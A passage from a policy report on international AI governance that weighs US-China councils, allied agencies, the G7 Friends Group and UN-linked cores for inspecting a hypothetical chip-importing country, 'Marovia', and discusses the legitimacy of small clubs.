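Another way to save time is to let a few AI powers make the urgent decisions. Scher and colleagues would start with a US-Chinese council because an agreement is easier to change if fewer countries must approve each change. By their estimate, if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the two powers paused without controlling anyone else, another country would probably catch up in a couple of years.

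With both powers on the council, inspectors could reach Marovia quickly, and Marovia would have little chance of playing one power against the other. The design is much weaker if the suspected country sits on the council. It provides a wider coalition but has no UN forum where other countries could challenge the council's decisions.

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Haydn Belfield sees some advantage in including China in an AI agency but thinks one made up of American allies is more likely. He cites general rivalry, China's objections to American chip controls and Western fears of Chinese espionage. Countries could join to gain easier access to chips, which would suit the version of Marovia that imports all of them. Such an agency would do nothing to reassure the United States and China about each other. Belfield treats inspections as a long-term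 goal and notes that the atomic agency approved its model inspection agreement in the early 1970s, more than a decade after its founding.

The G7 and its Friends Group are already a looser example of a core with a wider group. The G7 wrote its code for AI developers, then invited other governments into the Friends Group in 2024. According to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the group has 54 member states and the EU. It can spread the G7's ideas quickly, but supporting a voluntary code gives no one the right to question Marovia about its data centre.

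Governments could also attach a small core to the UN. The core would run inspections, control chip supplies and report to a forum where every country could question the evidence. This could be one form of the institution that the 20-country statement asked the UN to explore. In Marovia's case, the core would act quickly, and the forum would make the evidence harder to dismiss as a rival's invention. The forum couldn't force the United States or China to open a site, but it would let other countries see which had refused.

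### The legitimacy of a small club

The main objection to a core group is that most countries would have to follow rules they did not write. Trager and colleagues accept that a club of aligned countries could agree faster and share sensitive information more easily, but they say other countries might see its rules as illegitimate and be less willing to comply. Hatz reports that Emery-Xu and colleagues make a related criticism, that a club of advanced states could deepen global inequality, as critics say the nuclear regime has done.

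Membership rules can exclude a rival from the start. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) notes that the G7, the OECD and the Council of Europe tie AI governance to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. China's proposals emphasise sovereignty, development and wider access. A club based on the first set of values would have trouble admitting China, one of the two countries whose AI most needs checking. Choosing members by computing power would avoid that problem but leave out most of the world.

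The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) instead calls for a UN-centred system with fair representation for all countries. The conference is based in Beijing, but Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences led the work jointly. A more representative system would answer the objection, but the slow steps in Marovia's case would remain unless governments also gave someone the power to act quickly.

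Supporters of a club reply that it can start small and grow. Trager, Kreps and Harack suggest in *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI* that a few major players could set the first standards and use trade to draw others in. The full proposal would give board seats to countries without frontier AI and allow basic standards for everyone alongside stricter ones for a smaller group. Ho and colleagues are less sure that a club can grow this way, because its early decisions may make other countries harder to enlist.

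The example of the money-laundering task force partly supports the reply, because its standards spread far beyond the few countries that founded it. But many of the countries that accepted those standards had little say in them. An AI club could put similar pressure on a chip importer like Marovia, but it would still need help from countries outside it, because a ban fails if neighbouring countries buy the chips and resell them. Those neighbours are more likely to cooperate if they helped to write the rules and can see the evidence against Marovia.
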